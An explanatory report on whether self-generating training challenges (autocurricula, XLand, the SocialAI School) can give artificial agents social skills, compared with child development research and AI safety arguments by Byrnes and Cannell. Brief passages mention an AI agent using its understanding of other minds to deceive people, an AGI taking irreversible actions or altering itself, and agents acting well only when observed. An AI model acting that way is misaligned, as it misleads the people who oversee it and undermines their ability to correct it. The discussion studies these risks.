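# Autocurricula and open-ended environment generation for learning social skills

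## What is being asked, and the concepts it needs

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that arises because interacting learners keep changing what each of them must adapt to. The term comes from research on artificial agents, where autocurricula are one of two ways to keep giving a learner new problems. The other is procedural generation, in which a program with adjustable parameters, rather than a human designer, produces the worlds or games. Researchers have used both, often together, to train agents that navigate unfamiliar terrain, play hide and seek, and beat expert players at board games. It is much less clear whether these methods can teach an agent to deal fairly with others.

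Siblings between two and four can have 7.65 disputes an hour, with an average of 10.69 moves in each, according to earlier work by Perlman and Ross cited in *The Essential Ingredients of Successful Sibling Relationships* (Kramer, 2010). Kramer argues that, in moderation, such conflict gives children practice in managing disputes and understanding other people. Kramer (2014) describes sibling ties as involuntary and permanent. A three-year-old who wants her brother's toy therefore can't pick an easier opponent, and if she takes it in the morning, she will face him again in the afternoon, when he may well remember losing it.

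Children take years to start sharing fairly. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children four scented stickers and let them share any number with a child they did not know. Three- and four-year-olds gave away 0.50 stickers on average, five- and six-year-olds 1.15, and seven- and eight-year-olds 1.71. But when other children of the same ages were asked how many they should share, even the youngest said about half. Smith and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds already know the rule, and that as children get older they give it more weight when following it means giving something up.

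The evidence that siblings in particular do the teaching is mixed. Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025), in *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, tested 54 toddlers aged 18 months and found no link between having siblings and expecting a fair division, although an earlier study by Ziv and Sommerville had found one in younger infants. Toddlers who attended preschool reacted more to unfair outcomes, but there were only twelve of them. Findings on siblings and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, are also mixed, and *A Reciprocal and Dynamic Development Model for the Effects of Siblings* suggests that how siblings interact explains them better than whether a child has a sibling.

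*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D environment from DeepMind. A program lays out a walled space, puts cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in it, and gives a goal to the agent and to each of up to two co-players (a co-player is any other agent in the environment, whether opponent or partner). The agent sees a first-person image and its own goal, but not its co-players' goals. Each goal is a statement about physical relations, for instance that the agent is holding a purple sphere and standing near a yellow one, and the agent earns a reward at each moment when the statement is true. The game ends after 900 time steps, which is two minutes at real speed. The training system keeps supplying different worlds, games and co-players, and adjusts the selection based on how well the agent has been doing.

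Both learners must deal with others who have their own goals. But the girl's problem also involves a history, a rule she already endorses, and a brother she will go on living with, while much of the agent's difficulty may be finding the sphere. Can training systems that generate their own challenges supply anything like the graded, escalating social challenges of childhood, or do they mainly produce physical and strategic difficulty?

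### Learning by trial and error

Nearly all the agents in this debate learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, improves its decisions by interacting with an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (such as a picture of what lies ahead), chooses an action (such as stepping left or picking up a cube), and gets a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In current work, the policy is a neural network.

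The agent's aim is a high total of reward over time, not a high reward at the next step. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the standard formalism, writes this total, the return, as

R_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where each r is a reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted; as γ approaches 1, distant consequences matter almost as much as near ones.

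The agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives, without being shown the right action. In policy gradient methods, which Samvelyan mainly uses, the training algorithm adjusts the network slightly so that actions that led to higher returns than expected become more probable and those that led to lower returns become less probable. Over millions of repetitions, these small adjustments add up to skilled behaviour. Training shapes behaviour only through its effect on the return, so if the rewards depend on where the cubes end up, an agent will learn to consider another player's wishes only so far as they affect the cubes.

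### When the others are learning too

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, extends the single-agent setting to n agents. Each agent has its own observations and reward, and the next state of the world depends on what all the agents do at once.

From any one agent's perspective, the other agents look like part of the environment. Stooke and colleagues make this explicit for XLand, where a co-player's actions can count as part of the transition function, the rule that determines how one state of the world leads to the next. Mathematically, a co-player can therefore be treated the same way as a rolling ball. But the co-player may change its policy in response to the agent's, so a policy that worked yesterday can fail today even though the physical environment is the same.

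Game theory supplies the vocabulary for this. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the highest expected return while the policies of all the others stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing alone. If J_i stands for agent i's expected return, π*_i for its own policy and π*_{-i} for everyone else's, the condition is

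J_i(π*_i, π*_{-i}) ≥ J_i(π_i, π*_{-i}) for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i.

An equilibrium in this sense need not be good for anybody. It is only stable.

How much the agents' interests conflict depends on the rewards. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, the rewards always add up to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In general-sum games, the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, as they do in most of family life.

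The best-studied problem in that area is the social dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. Suppose two children find a toy that is more fun to play with together, and each can either share it or grab it. The table shows invented payoffs, with the older child's first.

| | Younger child shares | Younger child grabs |
|---|---|---|
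| Older child shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Older child grabs | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the younger child shares, the older one gets 4 by grabbing and 3 by sharing. If the younger child grabs, the older one gets 1 by grabbing and nothing by sharing. Grabbing is the best response either way, and the same holds for the younger child, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to grab. Each then gets 1, though each would get 3 if both shared. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes such situations as tensions between individual and collective rationality.

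The better choice can change if the children meet repeatedly, as siblings do. Suppose each child shares until the other first grabs, and from then on always grabs. Sharing for ever is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1−γ). Grabbing now brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1−γ). With these payoffs, sharing is at least as good whenever γ is one third or more. A lasting relationship can therefore make sharing worthwhile for a child who gives even moderate weight to the future. It does not guarantee sharing, because two children who always grab are still in equilibrium, and learners who start there may never learn to share. In a simulated world, the agents must also carry out "share" or "grab" through long sequences of small movements. Researchers call this kind of game a sequential social dilemma.

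### Why the challenges should generate themselves

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks whose selection or order lets a learner make progress. The simplest way to provide one is for a designer to build the tasks by hand, but designers eventually can't build enough of them. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem": an agent can become only as clever as its environments require, so research needs ever more of them, and each one is slow to make, much like a video game. Samvelyan describes the result for the learner as a "learning wall", where training on a fixed set of challenges stops producing improvement.

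Learners can create new challenges for each other by interacting. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on the 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones on the same board produces a game that has occupied people for millennia, because every improvement by one player changes the problem for the other.

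A program can also generate training environments. The designer specifies what may vary (the position of walls, the bends of a racetrack, the goal of the game), and the program fills in the values. Each resulting environment is called a level. Some programs generate levels at random, regardless of how the learner performs. In unsupervised environment design, a teacher program picks or builds levels for a student agent based on the student's performance, so that difficulty can rise with ability.

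XLand uses both environment generation and an autocurriculum, since its tasks combine a generated world and game with co-players that come out of the same training process. The distinction still matters because the two methods have different limits. Designers can set the range of a generating program, but they must think of its parameters beforehand. Interacting learners can create problems for each other that nobody listed in advance, but there is no guarantee that those problems will be useful or get harder.

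### What makes a process open-ended

Many of these researchers want a process that keeps producing new material indefinitely, not just a long curriculum, and they call such a process "open-ended". In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally define a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

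The things, which they call artifacts, may be levels, strategies or designs for aircraft. An observer who has seen all the artifacts up to time t tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the size of the error and E for the average over chance. Novelty means that there is always something less predictable further on:

for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

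Learnability means that having seen more always helps:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

The novelty and learnability conditions each rule out a process that only seems rich. A television showing random static is learnable for a while, but once the observer has learned that the picture is uniform noise, no later picture is harder to predict than the last, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the surprises return, but knowing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. An endless supply of random levels could fail in either way.

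Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a machine that keeps producing new aircraft designs. A mouse would find the designs novel but could not learn the principles behind them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them all and find nothing new. The machine is open-ended only for the third observer, a human engineering student. The period of observation matters in the case of AdA, an agent trained in XLand2, which succeeded XLand and has 25 billion possible task variants. AdA kept showing human observers new abilities for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the limited size of the agent's network, and they class AdA as finitely open-ended, with a horizon of roughly one month.

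In this definition, what counts as interesting depends on the error measure, which reflects what the observer is trying to predict. An observer who tracks routes and tools might therefore find a system open-ended, while another who tracks only how the agents treat each other sees the same few behaviours repeat. Both would be right. We therefore cannot infer anything about social challenge from a claim that an environment is open-ended unless we know which features the observer was trying to predict.

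### Physical, strategic and social complexity

This report distinguishes three kinds of difficulty that a system can produce, using its own working definitions, which overlap. Physical complexity is difficulty that would remain if the co-players were removed. Strategic complexity comes from having to anticipate and counter a co-player's moves. Social complexity comes from what particular others want, know, expect and remember, and from rules shared with them.

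Two agents carrying a table through a doorway face all of these. The table is heavy and too wide to go through flat, so someone has to work out that it must tilt. This problem is physical, and a single strong agent would face it too. Each carrier must also allow for what the other will do. If both back towards the door, they pull against each other, and if one lets the weight sag, the other has to notice and respond, perhaps by setting the table down. This problem is strategic, and it would arise with any partner of similar skill who behaved the same way.

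Now suppose the partner wants the table in the kitchen, not the garden, and cannot see the step behind him. He expects to be told about the step because he was told last time, and he still resents having carried the heavy end yesterday. In this household, whoever walks backwards also sets the pace. You could not learn any of this from the table's weight or the movements available to the carriers. A rough test is to replace the partner with someone just as strong and skilful who has different wishes, knowledge or memories. If the right way to behave changes, some of the difficulty was social.

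Deception shows how the categories overlap. Feinting towards the kitchen and then turning for the garden is a strategic move, but it depends on what the other carrier believes and expects, and it may make him trust the next signal less. The test also gives a mixed result for XLand. The agent has to infer a co-player's hidden goal, which is a social demand under the definition above, and Stooke and colleagues list theory of mind among the abilities their environment requires. But as formally described, the agent's policy uses only what it has observed since the current game began, so it cannot take into account how a co-player behaved in an earlier game.

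*Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (Lippi, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) describes a path along which an artificial system might develop, from a sense of agency (learning what its own actions bring about) to pursuing goals, then to strategic thinking, and at the collective level to communication, coordination and institutions. These stages cover much of the same ground as the definitions used here, but they are an order of development, with strategic thinking before communication. The definitions here sort sources of difficulty and leave open which a learner meets first, and the three-year-old with the toy seems to meet them all at almost the same time.

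### The positions

On the developmental view, childhood's challenges come from other people and from inborn drives, so a training system needs some counterpart to both for such challenges to work. Proponents of autocurricula expect interacting learners to create the curriculum for one another, because each learner poses new problems for the rest as it improves. Researchers in unsupervised environment design would have a teacher program generate worlds suited to what the student can almost do. Others hold that a program must generate partners together with worlds, since the same partner may be easy to deal with in one world and hard in another. And some would have language models write the social situations, because human text contains many quarrels, favours and promises that a list of physical relations leaves out.

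## The developmental view: childhood's challenges come from other people and inborn drives

Developmental psychologists have spent about a century recording the order in which children learn to deal with other people. Proponents of the developmental view hold that any artificial curriculum in social skills should be judged against that record, because childhood is the only process known to produce socially competent adults. They add that children keep trying to get along with others because they are born with motives that make other people matter to them. If this view is right, generating more environments will not make up for poor social partners or for a learner without such motives.

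### What gets harder, and in what order

Mildred Parten, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, made the best-known attempt to grade children's play. Between October 1926 and June 1927, she watched 42 nursery-school children, from under two to nearly five years old, for one minute at a time during free play. *Mildred Parten and her Six Stages of Play* (Thomas, 2023) describes her six categories. A child may be unoccupied, watch others play, or play alone. In parallel play, she uses similar toys beside other children without trying to influence them. In associative play, the children talk about what they are doing and share toys, but each does as she likes. In cooperative play, they have a common goal and different roles.

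In Parten's sandbox example, children in parallel play each fill a cup, and anybody may come or go. In associative play, they swap cups and invite others to join. In cooperative play, one child proposes what they should all do, the children criticise each other, and they control who may join or leave. Cooperative play gives them much more to disagree about, and the group can leave somebody out.

Older children in Parten's group played more socially, and most of the cooperative play came from children over three. By age five, associative and cooperative play are the most common forms, according to CCCOnline's *Types of Play*. But Parten saw parallel play at every age, so children keep doing it after they become capable of more social play. Bakeman and Brownlee's *The Strategic Use of Parallel Play* (1980) found that three-year-olds often played beside a group shortly before joining it. Some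 critics doubt that these are stages, since a child's play also depends on how well she knows the place and the other children. Thomas points out that Parten had raised this herself.

Children's understanding of other minds has a clearer order. Wellman and Liu (2004), in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, gave 75 children aged three to five a set of short tasks, five of which formed a scale. In the easiest, the child has to recognise that someone else may want something different from what she wants. In the second, she has to recognise that someone may believe something different from what she believes when neither of them knows the truth. In the third, she has to recognise that a person who has not looked inside a box does not know what it contains. The fourth tests her understanding of false belief. She finds a toy pig in a box made for sticking plasters, and has to say what someone who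 has never opened the box will think is in it. In the hardest, she has to recognise that a person can feel one thing and show another. For 80% of the children, the results fitted this order exactly, so a child who passed one task had also passed all the easier ones.

The order varies somewhat between cultures. Wellman and colleagues (2006) found that children in Beijing tended to understand that a person can be ignorant before they understood that two people can hold different opinions, which reverses two steps of the American sequence. Shahaeian and colleagues (2011) found the same reversal in Iran. One explanation is that parents in China and Iran talk more about what is known and worth learning, while parents in the United States and Australia talk more about what each person thinks. Evidence also suggests that conversation affects how fast children progress. Peterson, Wellman and Liu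 (2005) tested deaf children who had learned to sign late, mostly because their parents could hear and did not sign fluently. These children went through the steps in the same order as other children, but years later. This is unusually good evidence for the developmental view, because the children's main disadvantage was limited access to other people's conversation.

The ages at which children develop these abilities are less certain than the order. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) reported that infants looked longer when an adult reached for a toy in its true location even though she had not seen it move there. This suggests that infants have some grasp of false belief years before they can pass a spoken test. Later attempts to replicate such findings in infants have had mixed results.

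Peskin and Ardino (2003) looked for the same understanding in everyday behaviour by having three-, four- and five-year-olds play hide-and-seek and keep a secret. Most of the three-year-olds could do neither, the older children did much better, and success went together with passing false-belief tests. A three-year-old can run, crouch and stay behind a sofa, so the physical part of hide-and-seek is within her reach. She still fails if she announces where she is going to hide, because the point of the game is that the seeker should not know. (Artificial agents have also learned a version of hide-and-seek, in which much of the skill lies in moving boxes and ramps.)

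Children also treat rules differently as they get older. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Jean Piaget asked Swiss boys to teach him marbles, then asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. The youngest handled the marbles as they pleased. Slightly older boys copied the rules of bigger ones, but each played his own game, and everybody could win. At around seven or eight they began trying to beat each other, so they needed common rules, but they still gave conflicting accounts of them. By eleven or twelve they knew the rules in detail and enjoyed arguing about them. Younger boys thought the rules were sacred, even though they broke them all the time. From about age ten, boys accepted that players could change a rule if everyone agreed.

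Later work suggests that Piaget underestimated young children. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Wyman and colleagues (2009) in which children protested when somebody broke the rules of a game, with remarks like "No! It does not go like this!" The paper places this kind of protest after a change at around three years old. Smetana (1981) found that preschoolers judge hitting to be wrong even where no rule forbids it, but think it matters where they put their things only if there is a rule about it. So young children do not treat all rules as equally sacred. The ability to negotiate rules seems to come later.

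### How partners adjust the difficulty

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help from an adult or a more capable peer the "zone of proximal development". In *Mind in Society*, a collection published in English in 1978, he gives the example of two children who can both solve problems at an eight-year-old's level alone. With help, one reaches a nine-year-old's level and the other a twelve-year-old's. A test of what each can do alone would score them the same, although they are ready for quite different lessons. Automatic methods of adjusting difficulty could miss this difference, because they usually go by how well the learner performs unaided.

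Vygotsky also thought that people first exercise many higher abilities with others and later internalize them. As Kovač and colleagues explain, a child first counts out loud with someone guiding her, and later counts in her head. On this account, the skill starts as something the two do together, so the partner does more than speed up learning.

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, studied how a tutor gives this help when children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. They called it scaffolding. The task stays the same, but the adult does the parts that are still too hard for the child and hands them over as she becomes ready. At first the child may not be interested in the pyramid, so the adult joins a few blocks in front of her. Then the adult passes her blocks to connect. Later, she picks up the blocks herself and the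 adult makes suggestions. After that, the adult only confirms what she has done, and eventually she builds the pyramid alone.

Jerome Bruner also described "formats", routines whose structure stays the same while the details change. In peek-a-boo, something always disappears and comes back, but it can be a face or a toy, hidden by hands or a cloth, for a short time or a long one. The fixed structure gives the child something to rely on while she learns to handle the variation.

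It is unclear how much of this help children need. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (Byrnes, 2026) cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who concludes that direct teaching is rare across cultures and that adults who do it are mostly trying to manage the child's behaviour. Byrnes therefore suspects that people from educated Western societies overrate instruction and feedback, and that children learn much more by watching. If so, a patient adult with a pile of blocks is one culture's way of helping a child learn, and children elsewhere may find the right level of difficulty by choosing what to watch and try.

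### The standard this sets

Childhood's social challenges have four properties that a training system would need to match. They come in a rough order, recur with the same people, and involve rules that those people share. Partners also adjust the challenges to what the child can do.

The evidence for these is uneven. The mental-state scale gives good support for an order, but results from Beijing and Tehran show that designers should not treat one sequence as fixed. Adjustment certainly happens, but Lancy's work casts doubt on whether it has to be deliberate. Recurrence is obvious in family life, but the mixed findings on siblings make it hard to say how much it contributes. For shared rules, three-year-olds hold others to the rules of a game, but the sticker experiment suggests that they are slower to follow a rule that requires them to give something up.

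Some of these properties are easier to build than others. A designer can arrange situations by difficulty if someone can say what makes one harder than another. Recurrence requires agents that remember each other after a game ends, which the XLand agent described earlier cannot do. Shared rules require co-players that notice and respond to violations. A rule that only the scoring program enforces is closer to a law of physics, since no one can resent a violation or agree to an exception.

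None of these properties explains why a child should care about any of it. Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist whose theory Kovač and colleagues adopt, describes two large steps in children's social development. At around nine months, children begin to form a "we" with one partner, in which both know that they are attending to the same thing. At around three years, they begin to think of themselves as members of a group that does things in a certain way. Tomasello calls these steps maturational, meaning that they need both biological maturing and the relevant experience. He also considers motives very important to this development. In one experiment, four-year-olds who watched someone pour rice copied a useless preliminary movement along with the useful ones. One proposed explanation is that children copy such movements to belong, although researchers still dispute it.

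### The SocialAI School

Kovač and colleagues turned part of this psychology into a set of training environments. Much multi-agent research is about how conventions emerge among learners who start with none. Kovač and colleagues are more interested in how an agent could enter an existing culture, which they consider closer to an infant's situation.

Each environment is a room on a grid, with an apple that is usually out of reach and a scripted peer. The agent sees the seven-by-seven grid of squares in front of it and the conversation so far. It can move, turn, use objects and speak in simple set phrases. It has 80 steps to eat the apple, and earns a larger reward for eating it sooner. In a typical room there are two boxes, one of which gives access to the apple, and opening the wrong one blocks both. The agent can find out which box is right only from the peer.

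A branching structure called a parameter tree determines the social demands. For each new episode, the program starts at the root and picks the type of environment, such as one in which the peer has information or one in which the peer and the agent must cooperate. If the peer has information, the program then picks how the peer conveys it, which can be by pointing, naming a colour, calling out "Cold" to "Hot" as the agent moves, or demonstrating. Another parameter sets whether the agent must first make eye contact, say "Help, please", do both, or do neither. An experimenter can therefore change one social demand without changing the rest of the room.

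The scaffolding experiment tested whether practicing easier versions of a task helps an agent learn the full version. In the test rooms, the agent had to make eye contact, ask for help and then follow the hot-and-cold hints. The first agent trained only in these rooms. The second started with a mixture of rooms that required the whole introduction (eye contact and the request for help), part of it or none. The third started with the same mixture, but in some of its rooms the peer fetched the apple and left it for the agent to eat. Once the second and third agents reached a set success rate, they trained only in the test rooms. The first agent never learned the task. The other two did, and the third learned it faster than the second.

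This is the most direct evidence that a graded social environment can teach an artificial agent a social routine it otherwise fails to learn, but the result is modest. In another experiment, an agent without scaffolding learned a similarly complex introduction once it received a bonus for encountering a variety of words, so grading was not the only way to learn such a routine. Unlike Wood's tutor, the peer also did not watch the learner and gradually withdraw its help. Training mixed easy and hard rooms, then dropped all the easy ones at once.

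The agents also seem to learn narrow skills. Kovač and colleagues trained an agent to follow a pointing gesture towards boxes, levers and three other kinds of object. It also learned to open a door in a room without a peer. It succeeded in 95.2% of training episodes. When they put it in a room with two doors and a peer pointing at the correct one, it succeeded in only 45.2%, about what it would get by guessing. Although it had practised both following pointing and opening doors, it had apparently learned what pointing meant for each familiar object without learning that a person who points is trying to tell you something. Children can use pointing to find a hidden toy at 14 months.

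A test of role reversal had a similar result. Fletcher and colleagues (2012) found that children who had played one part in a two-person task learned the other part faster than beginners did, while apes showed no such benefit. Kovač and colleagues trained one agent to receive a marble from a peer and push it to its target, and a second agent to push the marble there alone. They then trained both agents to play the peer's part. The agent with social experience learned it slightly more slowly, probably because it had learned to wait for the peer and now had to go first. When the agents also trained on six other cooperative tasks, this difference disappeared.

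Language models did a little better. After seeing five worked examples, GPT-4 succeeded in 75% of 20 test rooms by choosing the box whose colour the peer had named. When the examples involved other objects, its success rate fell to 55%, close to chance. The experiment was small, with a difference of only four rooms, and much stronger models have appeared since it tested these ones from 2023.

Compared with childhood, the School has an order that its designers wrote by hand, and its introductions are a simple kind of shared rule. The scripted peer carries nothing over from one episode to the next, and it cannot be offended, won over or persuaded to change the routine. The agents' only motive for attending to the peer was to get the apple. Kovač and colleagues chose scripts to isolate single abilities, and they cover mostly skills that appear by about nine months, leaving out fairness and morality.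 They present the School as a first step, and their results don't rule out a richer version.

### Why a loving upbringing might not be enough

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the main difficulty lies in motive. He writes about brain-like AGI, a future system with general human-level intelligence that learns roughly the way a brain does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts with little built in and learns during the animal's lifetime, shaped by goals and rewards from a mostly hardwired steering subsystem. Byrnes argues in *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these innate rewards.

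Experience alone is therefore not enough. Byrnes argues that suitable innate social instincts plus suitable life experience give an AGI prosocial goals. A popular suggestion is to raise an AGI in a loving human family, but people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way from birth, often with serious injuries as a result. A loving family influences a human child because the child has innate social instincts that respond to it.

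Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, on why this is easy to miss. A child who feels unfairly treated may become resentful, and one whose parents are kind but firm may become kind. We tend to see the treatment as the cause and overlook the innate mechanisms behind the child's response, because every human has them. Natural selection produced these mechanisms in people who lived in tribes, and someone would have to build them into an AI. Yudkowsky thinks niceness that depends on upbringing is harder to program than niceness that doesn't.

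Byrnes adds that a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its childhood, once its designers released it, and he thinks it would eventually settle into whatever behaviour suited its innate rewards and its real circumstances. He compares it to children who move to a distant city and drop habits their parents worked hard to instil. He still thinks childhood matters, because people from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect does terrible damage. An AGI might also take irreversible actions, or alter itself, before later experience could correct what it learned early on.

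The first part of this argument is hard to dispute in reinforcement learning terms, because an agent rewarded only for apples has no reason to value the peer for its own sake. An agent could pass every task on Wellman and Liu's scale and use that understanding to deceive people more effectively. But the wolf and chimpanzee comparisons, which show that some animals lack what a human child has, don't establish how much would have to be added to a learner or whether a few simple drives would be enough.

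Byrnes also doubts that the AGI would need a literal family. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could get twenty years of experience in about a week, and thousands of hours of conversation with humans would slow training enormously. He suggests it might learn mostly by watching videos of people. Learning this way would lose much of what Vygotsky and Bruner valued, because a person in a video cannot adjust to the viewer.

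### Cannell's simulated societies

Jacob Cannell (2022) is more hopeful about what a social upbringing could do. His post *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, better known as "LOVE in a simbox", proposes raising agents in simulated worlds where they grow up together, cooperate and compete to survive. The worlds could start as text adventures and become as rich as a large video game. The agents would not know they were in a simulation, so they would have no reason to behave well for an audience.

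Cannell thinks that such agents would learn what others value "for free", because an agent living among intelligent neighbours must model what each of them wants to predict their behaviour well. Making the agent care about what they want is harder. The designer has to connect the agent's motivation to the representation of its neighbours' wishes in its network, but nobody can say beforehand where that representation will be.

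He believes that evolution solved this through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An animal is born with a crude detector for something important. As it learns about the world, part of its brain develops a much better representation of the same thing. The detector and the representation become active at the same moments, so the brain can find the better representation and attach the innate response to it. Human babies may have such a crude detector for faces. Byrnes mentions evidence in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that it responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. The method depends on timing and on a fairly normal early environment, which would explain why imprinting can go wrong when a young animal's surroundings are too unusual.

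In Cannell's plan, an agent starts out selfish. Its first drive is empowerment, which roughly means keeping as many future options open as possible, and this drive leads it to explore and acquire skills. Meanwhile, it learns to model other agents. Proxy matching then ties its motivation to their wishes or their empowerment, so that it becomes altruistic by the end of its development. Human judges score its behaviour without its knowledge. In the final test, an agent that has gained power over its world might have to choose between keeping that power and sacrificing itself to bring the others back to life.

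Cannell calls this a design sketch, and he offers no experiment in which an agent changed from selfish to altruistic. He expects the balance to be difficult and scores to fluctuate as an agent develops, much as selfish children can grow into generous adults.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree less than their tones suggest. Both want to work out how human social instincts operate and build something similar into AI, but they differ on how many drives that involves. Byrnes guesses that Cannell expects about five separate innate social reactions, while Byrnes himself expects around thirty. They also disagree about social status. Cannell argues that an infant learns early that its parents' beliefs strongly affect what it gets, and so tries to influence those beliefs in the same way that it learns to control its limbs. Seeking status would then be a consequence of empowerment in a world full of people.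 Byrnes replies that an infant cannot work out which actions will leave it with more options later, and that evolution must have supplied more specific drives that roughly serve that purpose.

This disagreement matters to anyone who hopes that social challenges can generate themselves. On Cannell's view, a learner with a few general drives would acquire many social motives just from growing up among others, so designers could concentrate on the society. Byrnes's view implies that the same society would produce agents that are very good at managing each other but want approval only as a means to something else. Designers could in principle test the two views by giving agents curiosity and empowerment but no social reward, letting them grow up together, and seeing whether they still sought approval when it no longer brought them any advantage.

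### Did social interaction produce the drives in the first place?

An obvious reply to Byrnes is that natural selection produced compassion and the wish for approval in humans without a designer. It acted on ancestors who lived among others who could help, cheat, exclude or remember them. The passage from Yudkowsky makes the same point. If social interaction created these drives once, it might do so again in a simulation, and a sufficiently long autocurriculum could supply Byrnes's missing ingredient. Cannell is encouraged by the same history, reasoning that if evolution could make selfish learners care about their kin, at least approximately, engineers should be able to do as well or better.

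Inborn drives need no designer, but evolution produced them by changing innate rewards over many generations, while each animal learned within its lifetime how to obtain those rewards. Most training systems leave the rewards fixed. In XLand, the program states the goal and gives the reward, and interaction with co-players changes only the policy, so the agents would not acquire new drives however long they played. To repeat what evolution did, a system would need an outer process that varies the agents' rewards and keeps the variants that do well. Each round of that process would have to include an agent's whole upbringing.

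Byrnes calls a learning algorithm that repeats animal evolution possible but "wildly impractical". Cannell proposes a shortcut in which designers raise a first set of agents, use analysis tools to find the circuits in which the agents represent each other's wishes, and install those circuits as detectors in the next set. Evolution could never copy learned knowledge into a newborn this way. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth trying but may not work, since it relies on finding the right circuits and on those circuits keeping their meaning in situations the first agents never met.

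Even a successful rerun of evolution might not produce the drives we want. Natural selection gave people compassion, but it also gave them rage, pleasure in others' misfortune and a lust for power. Byrnes would remove those last three before installing human instincts in a machine. Which drives a simulated society favoured would depend on whether its members had relatives to protect, met the same neighbours repeatedly, and could cheat and then move on.

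## The view that interacting learners create the curriculum

Proponents of autocurricula focus more on the other learners around a learner than on what it is born with. Leibo and colleagues, who coined the term, point out that early photosynthesizers released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and that many later organisms evolved to depend on it. Any species' innovation can similarly change the world for other species and give them a new problem. Leibo and colleagues expect artificial learners to create new problems for each other too, without a designer deciding what comes next.

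### How one learner's progress becomes another's task

A learner among other learners has to work out which strategy to follow and how to carry it out with the movements available. Suppose two children are playing tag around a parked car. The girl chases by running straight at the boy. His best response is to keep the car between them, which takes practice because he has to watch her and match her speed. Once he can do it, running straight at him no longer works, so her best response is now to feint one way and go the other, which she has to learn. Once she has, his circling starts to fail, and he needs to learn something new.

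Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with others. A challenge can be beneficial, as when an animal drifts to an uninhabited island, where it may be able to live by foraging in a way that failed on the crowded mainland.

Challenges of this kind offer a way to avoid an old problem in reinforcement learning. An agent that always does what has worked best so far stops discovering anything new, but trying things at random loses reward and rarely uncovers a complicated skill. Designers usually look for a compromise between the two. In the game of tag, each child can do whatever currently works best, without deliberately experimenting. Because what works best keeps changing, both children try things they would never have tried alone. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

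The challenges in tag are exogenous, meaning they come from a rival at the same level. A long series of such challenges is an arms race. One theory attributes human intelligence to an arms race in which people rose in their group by manipulating others, so everyone benefited from getting better at manipulation, until brains could not grow any larger.

### Conflict inside a group

Endogenous challenges come from competition or poor coordination among the parts of something larger. A body faces one when cancerous cells multiply at the expense of the rest, and an insect colony faces one when workers start laying their own eggs. Leibo and colleagues treat human groups the same way. When herders share a pasture, each gains by adding another animal, but the damage to the grass falls on everyone. One herder who holds back cannot save the pasture. The solution has to change many people's behaviour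 at once, so Leibo and colleagues describe it as an innovation by the group.

Such a solution is often an institution, by which they mean a system of rules, norms or beliefs. The village might agree to fine anybody who grazes too many animals, to make overgrazing unprofitable. But then someone has to watch the pasture and collect the fines, and each herder would rather leave that to the others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. If the village hires a watchman, someone has to make sure he does his job. Leibo and colleagues conclude that social dilemmas have a "no-free lunch" property, because resolving one creates another elsewhere. They think this could produce a sequence of challenges that grow steadily in scope and complexity.

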